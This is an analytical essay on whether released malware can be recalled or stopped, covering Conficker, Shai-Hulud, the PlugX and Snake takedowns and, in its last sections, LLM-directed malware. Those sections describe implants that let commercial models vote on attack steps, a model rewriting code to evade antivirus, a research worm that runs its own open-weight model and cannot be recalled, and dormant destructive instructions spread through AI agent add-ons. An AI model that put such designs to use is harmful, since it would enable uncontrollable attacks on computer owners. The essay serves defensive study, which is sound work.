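
In *Know Your Enemy*, Leder and Werner (2009) considered how defenders might use the update system to remove the worm. A sinkhole would identify the infected machines, and defenders could then make each one download and run a removal program. They gave up the idea because it required forging the update's signature, which was practically impossible with keys of that length. Instead they published tools that a machine's owner or network administrator could run, including a scanner to find infected machines and a program to remove the worm from memory.

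The signature kept outsiders from giving Conficker orders through the channel its author had built, but there may have been other ways in. Leder and Werner had also written a section on exploitable flaws in Conficker, but left it out of the public version because the group fighting the worm asked them to. Members of that group later described possible ways to hijack the botnet, which they thought would take considerable effort.

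### The Conficker Working Group

The people who organised against Conficker in early 2009 had in mind a recent failure against another botnet, Srizbi. FireEye had been registering Srizbi's domains before the criminals could, but after about two weeks this became too expensive, and the criminals took the botnet back.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members. The group included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the companies that run domain endings such as .com and .info. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, waived its registration fees, and most participating registrars did not charge either. China's registry agreed to block the .cn names. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February and offered a $250,000 reward for Conficker's author,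 the group had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days.

Four days later, researchers identified a variant that could receive updates without contacting a particular domain. Another version, Conficker C, followed within weeks. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The worm's author could change that number in the code at almost no expense, but Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that registering all the names at market prices would have cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year.

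Each machine infected with Conficker C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If it chose them at random, a single name that defenders had missed would reach about 1% of the machines that day, whereas one missed name from the old list could have reached all of them. The author would have needed about 69 names to reach half the machines in a day. That many names would still have been easy to buy, and the group had to block all 50,000 because it could not know which ones the author would choose.

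Infected machines could also send each other new code. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009), by the same researchers at SRI International, describes how the machines found each other and passed the code directly into the running worm. Some members of the Working Group suspected that the 50,000 domain names were a decoy to keep them busy.

The group had to get the lists right every day, and it relied largely on volunteers, many of whom had other full-time jobs. Some machines upgraded to version C on 5 March. On 10 and 17 March the group missed some names, and more machines upgraded. (The Rendon Group gives the number of missed names as two in one place and three in another.) In all, nearly a million computers moved to the new version.

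Some of the names also belonged to real websites. Conficker was due to contact a domain owned by Southwest Airlines on 13 March, which might have swamped the site with traffic, so the airline redirected the domain to one of the group's sinkholes.

On 1 April the group blocked all the domain names and, despite much alarm in the press, nothing happened. A week later the author sent out another version, Conficker E, over the direct links between infected machines. It installed a spam program and fake antivirus software, probably for paying criminals. On 3 May Conficker E deleted itself and left version C in place.

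Nearly everyone interviewed for the history said the group had succeeded in keeping the author from controlling the botnet. That is fair for the older versions, which depended mainly on the blocked domains and made up most of the infections. It is much less true of version C, whose machines accepted a new program from the author while the block was working. The author never sent them anything more destructive, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to the group. According to the history, the author did not seem to have tried very hard.

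### Machines that nobody could order to stop

The group's members described their work to clean up infected computers as an "absolute failure" and "barely even touched". One thought it had been impossible from the start.

Conficker was hard to remove because it blocked access to antivirus companies' websites and could return from an infected USB drive if someone had saved files to it before cleaning the computer. Infections were heaviest where many people used pirated copies of Windows and seldom installed updates. Microsoft had published a fix a month before the worm appeared and a removal tool in January 2009, but both reached mainly people who kept their computers up to date.

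The published counts measure different things, but they agree that the infection lasted.

| Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2008 | 1 to 1.5 million computers | First version |
| Early February 2009 | Under 1 million and under 3 million active addresses | First and second versions, in that order |
| November 2009 | 5 to 13 million computers, from about 6 million addresses | First and second versions |
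| December 2009 | 300,000 to 400,000 addresses | Version C, down from over a million in April |
| 2015 | Nearly 1 million machines | Conficker as a whole |

The wide range for November 2009 reflects the same difficulty of turning addresses into machines as with WannaCry and Torpig.

The last figure comes from *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), which uses six years of sinkhole data to study how quickly countries cleaned up. The paper reports that the attackers had abandoned the botnet by then.

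Conficker's author could have ended most of this. The author had already written a version, Conficker E, that removed itself on a set date, and a signed file with the same instruction for the whole worm would have passed the check on any machine it reached. No such file came, and as far as the Rendon Group could tell, the author sent nothing at all after April 2009. The private key may still be on a disk somewhere, or its owner may have destroyed it out of fear of arrest. Either way, the infected machines were left without new instructions, because they would accept only files signed with that key.

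The signature also prevented some harm. Any criminal who understood Torpig's formula could have done what the Santa Barbara researchers did, with worse intentions. Conficker's signature kept out rival criminals as well as the people who wanted to clean the millions of infected computers. A maker could have kept this protection without making the infection permanent by adding an expiry date, as Stuxnet's makers did, since an expiry date needs neither a key nor a connection. Conficker's author gave an expiry date only to version E, which was meant to be temporary.

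The defenders also had to keep working for as long as machines stayed infected. The older versions still called their domains every day, so the group kept registering names months in advance. Some countries' registries stopped blocking names for version C because of the cost and their doubts about the legal basis. When the interviewer asked members of the group what they would have told themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer fight.

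### Does a supporting infrastructure make a weapon easier to correct?

Baiardi and Sammartino, two computer scientists at the University of Pisa, argue in *Cyber Weapons as Components of Weapon Systems* that critics underestimate cyber weapons by looking only at the payload. They describe a weapon as a set of modules for spreading, staying hidden, communicating and doing harm, supported by an attack infrastructure. This infrastructure is usually a network of hijacked machines that carries messages between the attacker and every copy. The attacker can use it to replace any module after release, whether to fix a bug, exploit a new weakness or choose different targets. One security update can defeat a particular version, but the weapon as a whole can survive.

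They expect control to improve too. Copies can report where they have landed so that the attacker can decide whether the machine is a target, and the attacker can order stray copies to delete themselves. They think Stuxnet misled people about this because it was unusual in having an offline target, and that ordinary malware is a better guide. Their main example is Emotet, which began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details, delivered many other criminals' payloads, and came back for a time after police took down its infrastructure in January 2021.

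Conficker supports the first half of the argument. Its author released five versions in less than five months, several of them in response to something defenders had just done. For example, the first version used a file from an outside website to locate other computers. After the website cut off access, the author included a copy of the file in the second version. Torpig also supports this half of the argument, because its controllers regained control of it through Mebroot's separate channel.

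The argument is weaker for the copies already installed. Only about a million machines moved to version C, and the several million others stayed on versions whose domains the Working Group held. New releases made Conficker's design more robust but did not help the copies they could not reach. To correct a weapon after release, someone needs a working route to each copy, the authority to command it and the wish to do so. The defenders cut the main route, and the author, who alone had the authority, lost interest or became afraid.

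Baiardi and Sammartino also conclude that defenders should dismantle an adversary's infrastructure as a preliminary step. Against a worm it can only be a first step, because cutting the channel leaves the spreading code running. Blocking Conficker's domains stopped most of its author's updates, but in May 2009 Symantec estimated that the worm was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. The group had good reason to accept this, since nobody could count on an anonymous criminal to use the channel to clean up the infections.

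### Shai-Hulud 2.0: a threat against cutting the channel

Conficker kept running when it lost contact with its author. The second version of a worm called Shai-Hulud, which appeared in November 2025, reportedly responded to losing contact in a more harmful way.

Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of software packages that programmers' computers download and install automatically. On an infected machine, the worm looked for passwords and access tokens. If these let it publish someone's packages, it published infected versions of them. It stored what it stole on GitHub, where programmers keep their code. GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, reported that the worm contained a dead man's switch that would try to destroy the user's files if a copy lost access to both GitHub and npm.

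npm had to remove infected packages and cancel stolen tokens to stop the spread, and GitHub had to take down the publicly posted passwords to protect the victims. These were ordinary, urgent steps, but together they could trigger deletion on an infected machine. GitLab warned that mass action by the services might set off destruction on thousands of machines at once. But if the services did nothing, the worm would reach more developers every hour, and each new victim would face the same risk of deletion.

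GitHub, which owns npm, went ahead with removals. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the worm then destroyed files on any scale. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a programmer who lost a folder might not have connected the loss with the worm or reported it. The result would also have depended on when each copy tested its access. A copy that tested only when it started, as WannaCry did with its domain, would not have detected a token cancelled an hour later. Many machines that install packages are also temporary build servers, which hold few files that their owners would miss.

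If its makers meant the switch as a deterrent, they designed it poorly. A threat can restrain defenders only if they know about it, and they learned of this one from researchers who analyzed the worm. Defenders were also likely to trigger it by accident, because the usual first advice for an infected computer is to disconnect it from the network, which would cut off GitHub and npm together. An owner who knew about the switch would do better to turn the machine off and copy the disk before starting it again.

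In principle, the services might have had a gentler option. The Santa Barbara researchers kept Torpig-infected machines from looking elsewhere by acknowledging every message and doing nothing with the contents. A service could similarly block publishing from a stolen account but still let it log in, so that the worm's test succeeded, and cancel the token after the owner had cleaned the machine. That would take longer, and anyone else with the token could keep using whatever access remained.

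Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists package worms, packages published by AI agents, and destructive instructions planted in software among incidents that have already happened. He worries that someone could combine them. A dormant instruction might spread through a popular add-on for AI agents, wait for months, and then make every agent that had it delete files and backups at the same time. He found no public case of the whole sequence in evidence up to 5 August 2026.

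He also gives a worked example, with invented numbers, of how such a thing could spread between two kinds of agent. Within each kind, an infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, so either outbreak would die out by itself. Infections that cross between the kinds raise the combined rate to 1.092, just enough to keep spreading. Isolating the agents from each other and clearing their stored state lowers the rate to 0.381, which would stop the spread. These measures require no order to the infected agents, so they don't depend on who holds the key.

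## PlugX and Snake: removal orders sent by defenders

The researchers who controlled Torpig's command channel decided not to risk changing the malware's settings on infected computers. In 2023 and 2024, however, authorities in several countries used the command channels of two spying tools, PlugX and Snake, to make the implants on other people's computers delete or disable themselves. PlugX accepted commands from anyone who controlled the right internet address. Snake's makers had protected it with encryption and secret codes, which the FBI worked for years to get past.

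### An address for seven dollars

PlugX lets an operator browse, copy and delete files on an infected computer. Chinese state-linked groups have used it since about 2008. In 2020 one of them, which security companies call Mustang Panda, released a version that spread by USB drive. The US Justice Department says the Chinese government paid the group to develop that version.

SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* explains how the worm spread. It moved the files on a drive into a new folder and left a shortcut with the drive's name. Clicking the shortcut showed the files as usual but also copied the worm onto the computer, where it checked every 30 seconds for more drives to infect. The worm also copied certain files to a hidden folder on each drive, apparently to get them out of networks with no internet connection.

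All copies of this variant contacted the same IP address. *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Gabor Szappanos's 2023 report for Sophos, drew attention to these connections while describing outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. In September 2023, two researchers at the French security company Sekoia tried the address and found no server answering.

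Sekoia took over the address for seven dollars. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that the new server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests per second. Aimé and Meslay had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*.

Sekoia thought the worm had infected more computers than its operators could manage from one server, and that they had probably abandoned it for this reason. PlugX had a built-in delete command, which the operators could presumably have sent to every computer that contacted the server before they gave up its address, but they left the worm running. Conficker's author also abandoned that worm, but it accepted only signed commands, so no one else could control it. PlugX didn't check for a signature, so anyone who took over the address or could intercept the traffic could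 send it commands.

### Counting by address again

In six months the sinkhole recorded more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. In a one-day sample, about 15 countries accounted for more than 80% of the infections. Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States had some of the highest counts.

This variant did not send an identifier for each computer, so Sekoia could not check its count the way the Torpig researchers had. Here too, the daily figure is a better estimate of the botnet's size than the six-month total.

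SecurityWeek also reports an average of 20,000 new infections a day, but the daily count was still about 100,000 in April 2024. If every new infection had been an additional computer that stayed infected and online, the count would have passed three million within six months. Either computers were being disinfected or going offline almost as fast as the worm reached new ones, or many of the "new" infections were already infected computers with new addresses.

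### Two ways to remove the worm

Aimé and Meslay found that one reply from the server, the same for every computer, could remove the worm by using its own delete command. The USB drives stayed infected, however, and could reinfect the computer the next time someone clicked the shortcut.

Their second method was to send a small program through PlugX. It would clean the computer and any infected drive plugged in at the time, then move the owner's files back to their original location. The researchers called this "very intrusive". The program had to rearrange folders on a stranger's drive and delete the files that the worm had collected there. People could have lost their own documents if it made an error. Even if it worked correctly, it would have removed copies that might have shown an owner what the spies wanted.

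The second method also could not reach a drive that was unplugged when the program ran, because the program did not stay on the computer. Neither method could reach a computer on an isolated network, although Mustang Panda had apparently designed the worm to enter such networks.

Sekoia could have sent the delete command worldwide by itself, but it was worried about the legal consequences and left the decision to each country's police, cybersecurity authorities and computer emergency response teams. It called this approach "sovereign disinfection". A participating country would give Sekoia a list of networks it was willing to have cleaned. Sekoia needed the lists because some computers reach the internet through another country, for example over a satellite link, which makes their addresses misleading about where they are. For three months, the server would answer any infected computer on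 a listed network with a removal order.

This arrangement gave the decision to bodies that were accountable for it under their own law. It also meant that most countries took no action through the sinkhole. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 showed interest in removal and ten carried it out.

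### Ten countries and nine warrants

French judicial authorities had launched a removal operation by July 2024, and Sekoia was offering its method to other countries through Europol, the EU's police agency. The Hacker News (2024) reported that by late December the campaign had sent 59,475 removal orders to 5,539 addresses in ten countries. It mainly used the simpler method, which did not clean infected drives. Each address received almost eleven orders on average, possibly because many computers shared an address, some orders failed, or infected drives kept reinfecting computers.

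In the United States, the FBI worked with the French police, who by then had access to the server. According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, when an infected computer contacted the server, the server requested its internet address and sent the delete command if the address was in the United States. The worm then removed its files and the setting that started it with Windows, stopped running and deleted what was left of itself. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or send any of their contents back.

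A judge in Pennsylvania issued the first warrant on 28 August 2024. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI kept renewing it because an infected computer could receive the removal order only when it contacted the command server. The ninth and last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department made the operation public later that month and said it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

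At least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, more than ten times the number of computers the operation reached. This comparison probably understates the share of victims reached, since one computer can use many addresses in more than a year. The December affidavit gives better evidence that the work was unfinished, because it says the rate of removal had been "consistent". If the FBI had been working through a fixed group of infected computers, the daily number of removals should have fallen as fewer remained. A steady rate suggests that others kept appearing, whether newly infected, infected again or online for the first time in months.

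Infosecurity Magazine does not name the ten countries, so it is unclear whether they include the United States and whether the two totals can be added together.

### How quickly the survivors can replace what was lost

A stop order that reaches nearly every copy of a worm sounds like a success, but if the rest are still multiplying it may buy little time. Suppose one order stops a fraction *r* of all copies at the same moment. The remaining share is 1 − *r*, and after *n* doublings it has grown to (1 − *r*) × 2ⁿ of the old total. The worm is back where it started when this equals 1, which gives

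*n* = log₂(1 / (1 − *r*)).

For a worm with a million copies, the results are:

| Share stopped | Copies left | Doublings to regain the old total | If it doubles every day | If it doubles every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 3.3 | 3.3 days | 23 days |
| 99% | 10,000 | 6.6 | 6.6 days | 47 days |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10 days | 70 days |

Cutting the number of survivors to a tenth gains only another 3.3 doublings, however hard it was to do.

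The calculation assumes that the defenders send the order once, that the surviving copies keep doubling at the old rate, that the worm is not running out of new targets, and that it can reinfect cleaned machines. The last assumption held for PlugX, since an infected drive could reinfect a computer the day after the FBI had cleaned it. If owners also fixed whatever had let the worm in, the surviving copies would have fewer machines to infect and might never regain the old total.

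PlugX's daily count stayed roughly level, so the assumption of steady doubling does not fit it. The table better describes a worm in its first days, such as WannaCry on the Friday it appeared.

Defenders who hold the server can also repeat the order. If the surviving copies double and a new order then stops 90% of them, the total falls to a fifth of what it was (2 × 0.1 = 0.2). At that growth rate, the number of copies keeps falling as long as each order reaches more than half of them. But this works only if each order misses different copies. Orders never reach computers on isolated networks or drives that nobody uses. These copies may not spread for years, until somebody plugs an old drive into an office computer. The authorities would therefore have to hold the address and keep answering calls for as long as such drives exist, which nobody can promise in practice.

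### Impersonating Snake's operators

Snake was a much harder target. Officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) began developing it in late 2003 and used it to spy on governments, journalists and others in at least 50 countries. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant*, FBI agent Taylor Forry calls it the FSB's premier tool for long-term spying.

The FSB unit, which security companies call Turla, infected only hundreds of computers to lower the risk of discovery. Most of them served as relays. Stolen documents passed from one infected computer to another on their way to Russia, disguised as ordinary traffic, so the victim's network records showed no direct connection to the FSB. Snake encrypted each exchange and separately encrypted the commands inside it. Each implant responded only to messages that contained its own secret code.

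Sekoia could take control of PlugX by acquiring one address, but Snake had no single server to take over, so the FBI worked through its victims. In about 2016 it discovered infected computers at a company in San Jose, California, which agreed to let it monitor their traffic. That traffic led to infected computers at another organisation in Syracuse, New York, which also agreed, and the FBI continued this way for several years. However, one company let the FBI scan its computer but refused monitoring, another declined to cooperate, and a third had gone out of business and thrown the infected computer away.

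Snake's design made each of these computers valuable to the investigators. To contact others, every implant carried a file with the addresses and secret codes of a few, typically four, and some of the encryption keys. An owner who gave the FBI access to one computer therefore gave it part of what it needed to communicate with other implants. Over the years, FBI specialists learned to recognise and decrypt Snake's messages, and then to write their own.

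The FBI built a program called PERSEUS that contacted an implant while posing as another part of the Snake network. At first it only triggered a reply that confirmed the infection. Later the FBI could complete the whole exchange and issue commands that the implant accepted as coming from its operators. Forry does not explain how the FBI dealt with every layer of encryption, but the general weakness is clear enough. Snake's codes showed that a sender had the network's secrets, and the infected computers held copies of those secrets. Signed commands like Conficker's would not have had this weakness.

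A judge in New York approved the operation on 4 May 2023, and the FBI planned to carry it out around 8 May. The warrant listed eight US computers. PERSEUS sent the implant on each one commands to overwrite vital parts of itself and stop running. The FBI had tested the commands on infected computers, which kept working normally afterwards.

Forry's reason for doing this remotely was that the FBI did not have enough agents who understood Snake to visit every computer at the same moment. If it had disabled the implants one by one, the Russians could have noticed and then studied the method, changed the remaining implants or done more damage to the victims. Several foreign governments planned to act in their own countries at the same time, and the FBI did not ask for permission to send commands abroad.

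Disabling the implant did not secure the computers. The Justice Department warned that the operation had not fixed any weaknesses or looked for other malware. Turla often installed a keylogger alongside Snake, so it might still have had the owners' passwords and been able to log in again. The FBI had already seen Snake survive on some computers after their owners tried to remove it.

### Whether the authorities should change strangers' computers

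Both operations changed crime victims' computers without asking them. US law once made it hard to do this with a single warrant. In *United States v. Werdene* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit reviewed an FBI operation that had used one Virginia warrant to search the computers of thousands of users of a child abuse website. The court held that the judge had exceeded her authority under the rules of the time by issuing the warrant, but it did not exclude the evidence. The PlugX and Snake warrants both relied on the current rule, which allows one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers if they are in at least five judicial districts.

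A warrant must also identify the property to be searched, according to the rule quoted in Open Casebook's *Government Hacking*. The Snake warrant identified each computer individually, while the PlugX warrant covered any infected computer in the United States that contacted the server in the next two weeks. The FBI could not have listed these computers in advance because it learned which ones were infected only when they made contact. The judge therefore approved the method without knowing how many people it would affect or what their computers were used for.

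The authorities respond that they kept the method narrow. They used commands already built into the malware, tested them first, copied no documents and asked a court each time. An earlier warrant against the Emotet botnet, which accompanies FBI agent Blair Newman's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) for a Search* (2021), similarly did not allow agents to copy content or change how the computers worked beyond the steps it listed. These limits deal fairly well with the fear that police would use a removal order as an excuse to search the computers, but they cannot rule out accidents. The FBI could test PlugX's delete command on a range of computers, but not on every combination of hardware and software in several thousand homes and offices. No source reports that either operation damaged a computer, though an owner whose computer failed that week might not have known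 why.

Some people object to these removals even if they break nothing. In the comments on Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025), a reader argued that only an emergency with no other reasonable solution could justify such an action, and that malware active for years was not an emergency. Another reader opposed cutting off infected customers' internet access instead, because that would disable every device in the house and leave the computer infected.

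A gentler alternative is to warn the owners and let them act. Senki's *PlugX Infections* reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that sends security warnings to network owners, was working with Sekoia to do this. Warnings work best for organisations with technical staff. Many of the infected US computers were in private homes, and their owners had not noticed the worm in up to four years. If the authorities had only sent warnings, most of those computers would probably have stayed open to whoever next acquired the address. For PlugX, that is a strong case for sending the simple delete command, but not for sending a program that rearranges people's drives.

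The FBI's case for secrecy was weaker for PlugX than for Snake. For PlugX, the FBI asked to delay telling the owners until 11 January 2025, because publicity might lead the hackers to change the malware. But Aimé and Meslay had presented the delete command at a public conference in April 2024, and the press was covering the French operation before the first US warrant. The hackers had also lost the server they would have used to send a change. The FBI had good reason to wait with Snake, because Turla still controlled it and could have reacted within hours.

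Governments have repeatedly carried out these operations. In April 2021 the Justice Department (2021) sought a warrant to remove hackers' remote-access programs from Microsoft Exchange mail servers. In March 2022, US authorities removed Russian malware called Cyclops Blink from the devices that controlled a botnet, though the Justice Department said owners still had to fix the weakness themselves. A later operation, announced by the Justice Department, targeted home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over. A report on the PlugX operation by the technology publisher TechTarget describes such deletions as common FBI practice. As they become routine, judges may examine each request less closely, and the devices' owners can't object beforehand because they are told only afterwards.

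Owners of infected computers may never learn that defenders removed the malware. For PlugX, the FBI usually knew only a computer's internet address, so it asked internet providers to notify their customers and published an announcement on its website. An owner who missed both had no reason to check old USB drives, which the FBI's removal order could not clean.

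## Malware directed by language models

A person usually makes the decisions for malware, either writing them into the program in advance or sending them over a command channel. Since 2025, researchers have also found malware that gets some of its decisions from a language model, though it is still rare. According to Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026), a researcher at Cisco's Talos group expected dozens of published cases but found nine families, several of them only demonstrations. Months of searching added 20 samples that nobody had reported.

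Who can stop such malware depends mainly on where the model runs. If the malware sends its questions to a commercial AI service, the company can stop answering. But malware can also carry an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The model's maker cannot switch off those copies.

### CLOSEDQUORUM: four models and a short menu

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows implant that steals passwords and cryptocurrency and replaces the operator with a panel of commercial models. It can consult up to four models (DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini), asking each in turn what to do next.

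The models choose from a fixed list of actions. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) gives these as stealing data, injecting code or keeping the implant on the machine. Each answer counts as a vote, and the implant carries out the action with the most votes. If the vote is tied two to two, DeepSeek's choice wins.

The operator can watch without taking part. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* reports that the implant posts the models' votes, their stated reasons and the stolen data to the operator's server on Discord, a chat service. The link apparently carries messages only from the implant to the operator, so the operator could not use it to stop the implant. The simplest way to stop it would be to close the accounts it uses at the AI companies.

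Talos had to infer this behavior from CLOSEDQUORUM's code, because the publicly distributed copy had placeholders instead of access keys and a Discord address. Development versions showed that the developer could insert real keys while building the program. Talos thinks the developer meant to offer it to other criminals as a service, with a separate build for each customer. Talos linked the developer to forum posts about card fraud but found no confirmed victims. CLOSEDQUORUM is therefore weak evidence that such a tool would work, although it is good evidence that somebody designed and programmed one.

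It is also unclear how much the models add. Fetterman thinks the short list of actions matters because it lets the models act without a person guiding them, and he points out that the attack can continue while the attacker sleeps. Stuxnet could also continue its attack unattended, and it had no language model. An ordinary program could carry out three actions in a fixed order without needing four outside companies.

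### A stop that belongs to the provider

An AI company recognises a customer's program by its key, a string of characters that the program sends with every request. CLOSEDQUORUM would have to carry its operator's keys onto every machine it infected. The company could refuse a request, limit how many it answers, or cancel the key and close the account. SC Media lists all of these measures among those that could slow or halt the attack, and quotes Talos's conclusion that autonomy "exchanges some human limitations for model and infrastructure limitations".

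Using several models gives the operator some protection against account closures. If each of the four companies had an even chance of closing the operator's account in a given week, independently of the others, the chance that all four would do so that week would be one in sixteen. But the companies would probably not act independently for long, because a researcher who took apart a working copy could report the keys to all four on the same day. The companies are based in China, France and the United States, so no single government could easily order all of them to act. Closing one customer's accounts would also not disable the copies sold to other criminals, which would have different keys.

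Closing an account also leaves the implant on the computer. None of the reported menu options makes it stop or remove itself, so a provider could only cut off its instructions. The implant would presumably sit idle, and the operator would keep any passwords it had already sent.

The owner of an infected network can't easily block AI services, because employees may use them for work. Talos suggests looking instead for unusual combinations, such as an unfamiliar Windows program that sends similar requests to several AI services within a short time.

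The keys can also help researchers find this kind of malware. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search through a year of files submitted to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose makers had leaked their keys by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. But some were malware, which stops getting answers from the language model once the provider cancels its key.

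### LAMEHUG and SesameOp

Attackers had already used AI services against real victims in 2025. That July, CERT-UA, Ukraine's government incident response team, received reports of emails that impersonated ministry officials and carried a program called LAMEHUG. CERT-UA attributed it, with medium confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28 (The Hacker News, 2025).

LAMEHUG contained fixed descriptions of two tasks, collecting information about the computer and gathering documents. It sent these descriptions to a Qwen model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the model turned them into Windows commands. LAMEHUG ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers' server. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, says this was the first time the group had seen malware query a language model in a live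 operation.

The attackers used more than one account. The security company Cato Networks counted about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, which work much like keys, and Google thought the attackers had probably stolen the ones they used. To cut the attackers off, Hugging Face would have had to cancel every token, which might have interrupted the work of the customers they belonged to. Hugging Face does not seem to have said publicly what it did.

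Even cancelling all the tokens might not have stopped the operation for long. The Qwen model was open-weight, so the attackers could have rented a computer, run the model there and released a version of LAMEHUG that contacted it. The company renting them the computer, rather than Hugging Face, would then have been able to stop the operation. Google later found new samples with a different command channel, but it does not say that the change was a response to anything Hugging Face had done.

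According to Google, LAMEHUG ran the commands it received without checking them. Whoever answered its requests could therefore decide what happened on the victim's computer. Hugging Face could in principle have replied with a harmless command, or even one that removed the malware, as the French police and the FBI did with PlugX. That would have raised the same legal doubts about changing strangers' computers. The missing check was also a risk for the attackers, because a mistaken command from the model would have run too. Cato thought APT28 was testing the method in Ukraine, partly because little in the program was designed to hide it.

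SesameOp, an implant also from 2025, communicated with its operators through OpenAI's service but did not use a model to make decisions. Microsoft (2025) discovered it in July while investigating spies who had been inside a victim's network for several months. The operators left encrypted orders in an OpenAI account, where the implant collected them and posted its results. To anyone watching the network, the traffic looked like a program using OpenAI's service.

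OpenAI disabled the key and the account it believed the operators had used, and confirmed that the account had not used its models. This cut the channel, much as seizing a domain would have. It would not have affected the other malicious programs the spies had placed inside the network to relay and run their orders, so the investigators still had to find those.

SesameOp relied on an interface that OpenAI was due to retire in August 2026, so the implant would eventually have lost contact even if nobody had found it.

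OpenAI might have been able to send the implant an order of its own, as well as close the account. Microsoft describes several layers of encryption but no signature, and the key for reading orders was inside the implant. Someone who had taken the implant apart could therefore probably have written an order it would accept, and OpenAI controlled the service where it checked for orders. Microsoft does not mention any attempt to do this, and there was little need, because investigators were already working in the victim's network.

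PROMPTFLUX was an experimental program that used Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version was meant to do this every hour. Google was in a better position to respond than Hugging Face because it ran the model and employed the analysts who found the malware. It disabled the accounts and other resources involved and used what it had learned to make Gemini more likely to refuse such requests. PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into a computer, so this was an easy test. Google (2026) reported in February that it had again disabled accounts belonging to attackers who used its AI.

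### A worm that brings its own model

In the second design, the attacker gives up the convenience of a commercial service, and the provider can no longer stop the malware. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment with a worm built this way. The researchers, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs language models. They withheld many design details to avoid helping anyone build a similar worm.

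WannaCry attacked every computer through the same weakness. The experimental worm examined each computer, guessed its weaknesses and wrote an attack to match. When an attack failed, the worm could try another. Fixing any single weakness would therefore not have stopped it from spreading.

The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices.

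| Stage | Success rate | Average after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a weakness | 82% of attempts | 31.3 weaknesses |
| Taking full control of the machine | 44% of attempts | 23.1 machines |
| Starting a new copy there | 88% of machines it controlled | 20.4 machines |

When the worm failed, it was usually because it made mistakes in the attack code, even after it had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable method. It made up for this by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success on every machine, five attempts per machine would have taken about 94% of the network. The worm actually took 70%, which suggests that some machines were much harder than others and that retrying helped less on those.

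The researchers also tested the worm on three machines with weaknesses made public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. With access to published information about them, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. It could therefore use a newly published weakness without its makers retraining the model or releasing a new version of the worm, as long as it could get the information.

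These results come from an easy environment. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software or active firewall. Guan and colleagues say their results measure how well the worm can reason about realistic weaknesses, not whether it could find a few vulnerable machines in a well-protected network or avoid defenders who were looking for it. The paper was still under peer review when they released it.

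The experiment tested the worm's independence less directly than its spread. The worm is supposed to set up its model on captured machines with a suitable GPU, and the network had five machines for this purpose. But the researchers had only 30 GPUs for many networks running in parallel, so in the main experiment all copies used a model running on a shared pool of GPUs. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the worm spread faster. In a separate test, the worm set up the model and a new copy of itself on a captured machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

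### Why nobody could revoke it, and how defenders might stop it

The worm runs its model on the victims' hardware and uses no commercial AI key, so a provider cannot stop it by cancelling one. The model's maker has no part in its operation after publishing the parameters. The researchers kept the worm from using any commercial AI keys it found on captured machines, to show that it could work without them. A criminal would have no reason to impose this limit, and could use stolen keys until providers cancelled them, then return to the local model.

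The design also assumes that no person directs the worm after its release. Hugging Face and Alibaba could not recall it, and neither could its operator, unless the operator had added a way to send it orders.

Guan and colleagues conclude that disabling any subset of the captured machines would not stop the worm either. Each copy can attack other machines, and a surviving copy can reinfect a machine that its owner has cleaned. Copies on machines without a GPU send their queries to a captured machine that has one, and switch to another if that machine goes offline.

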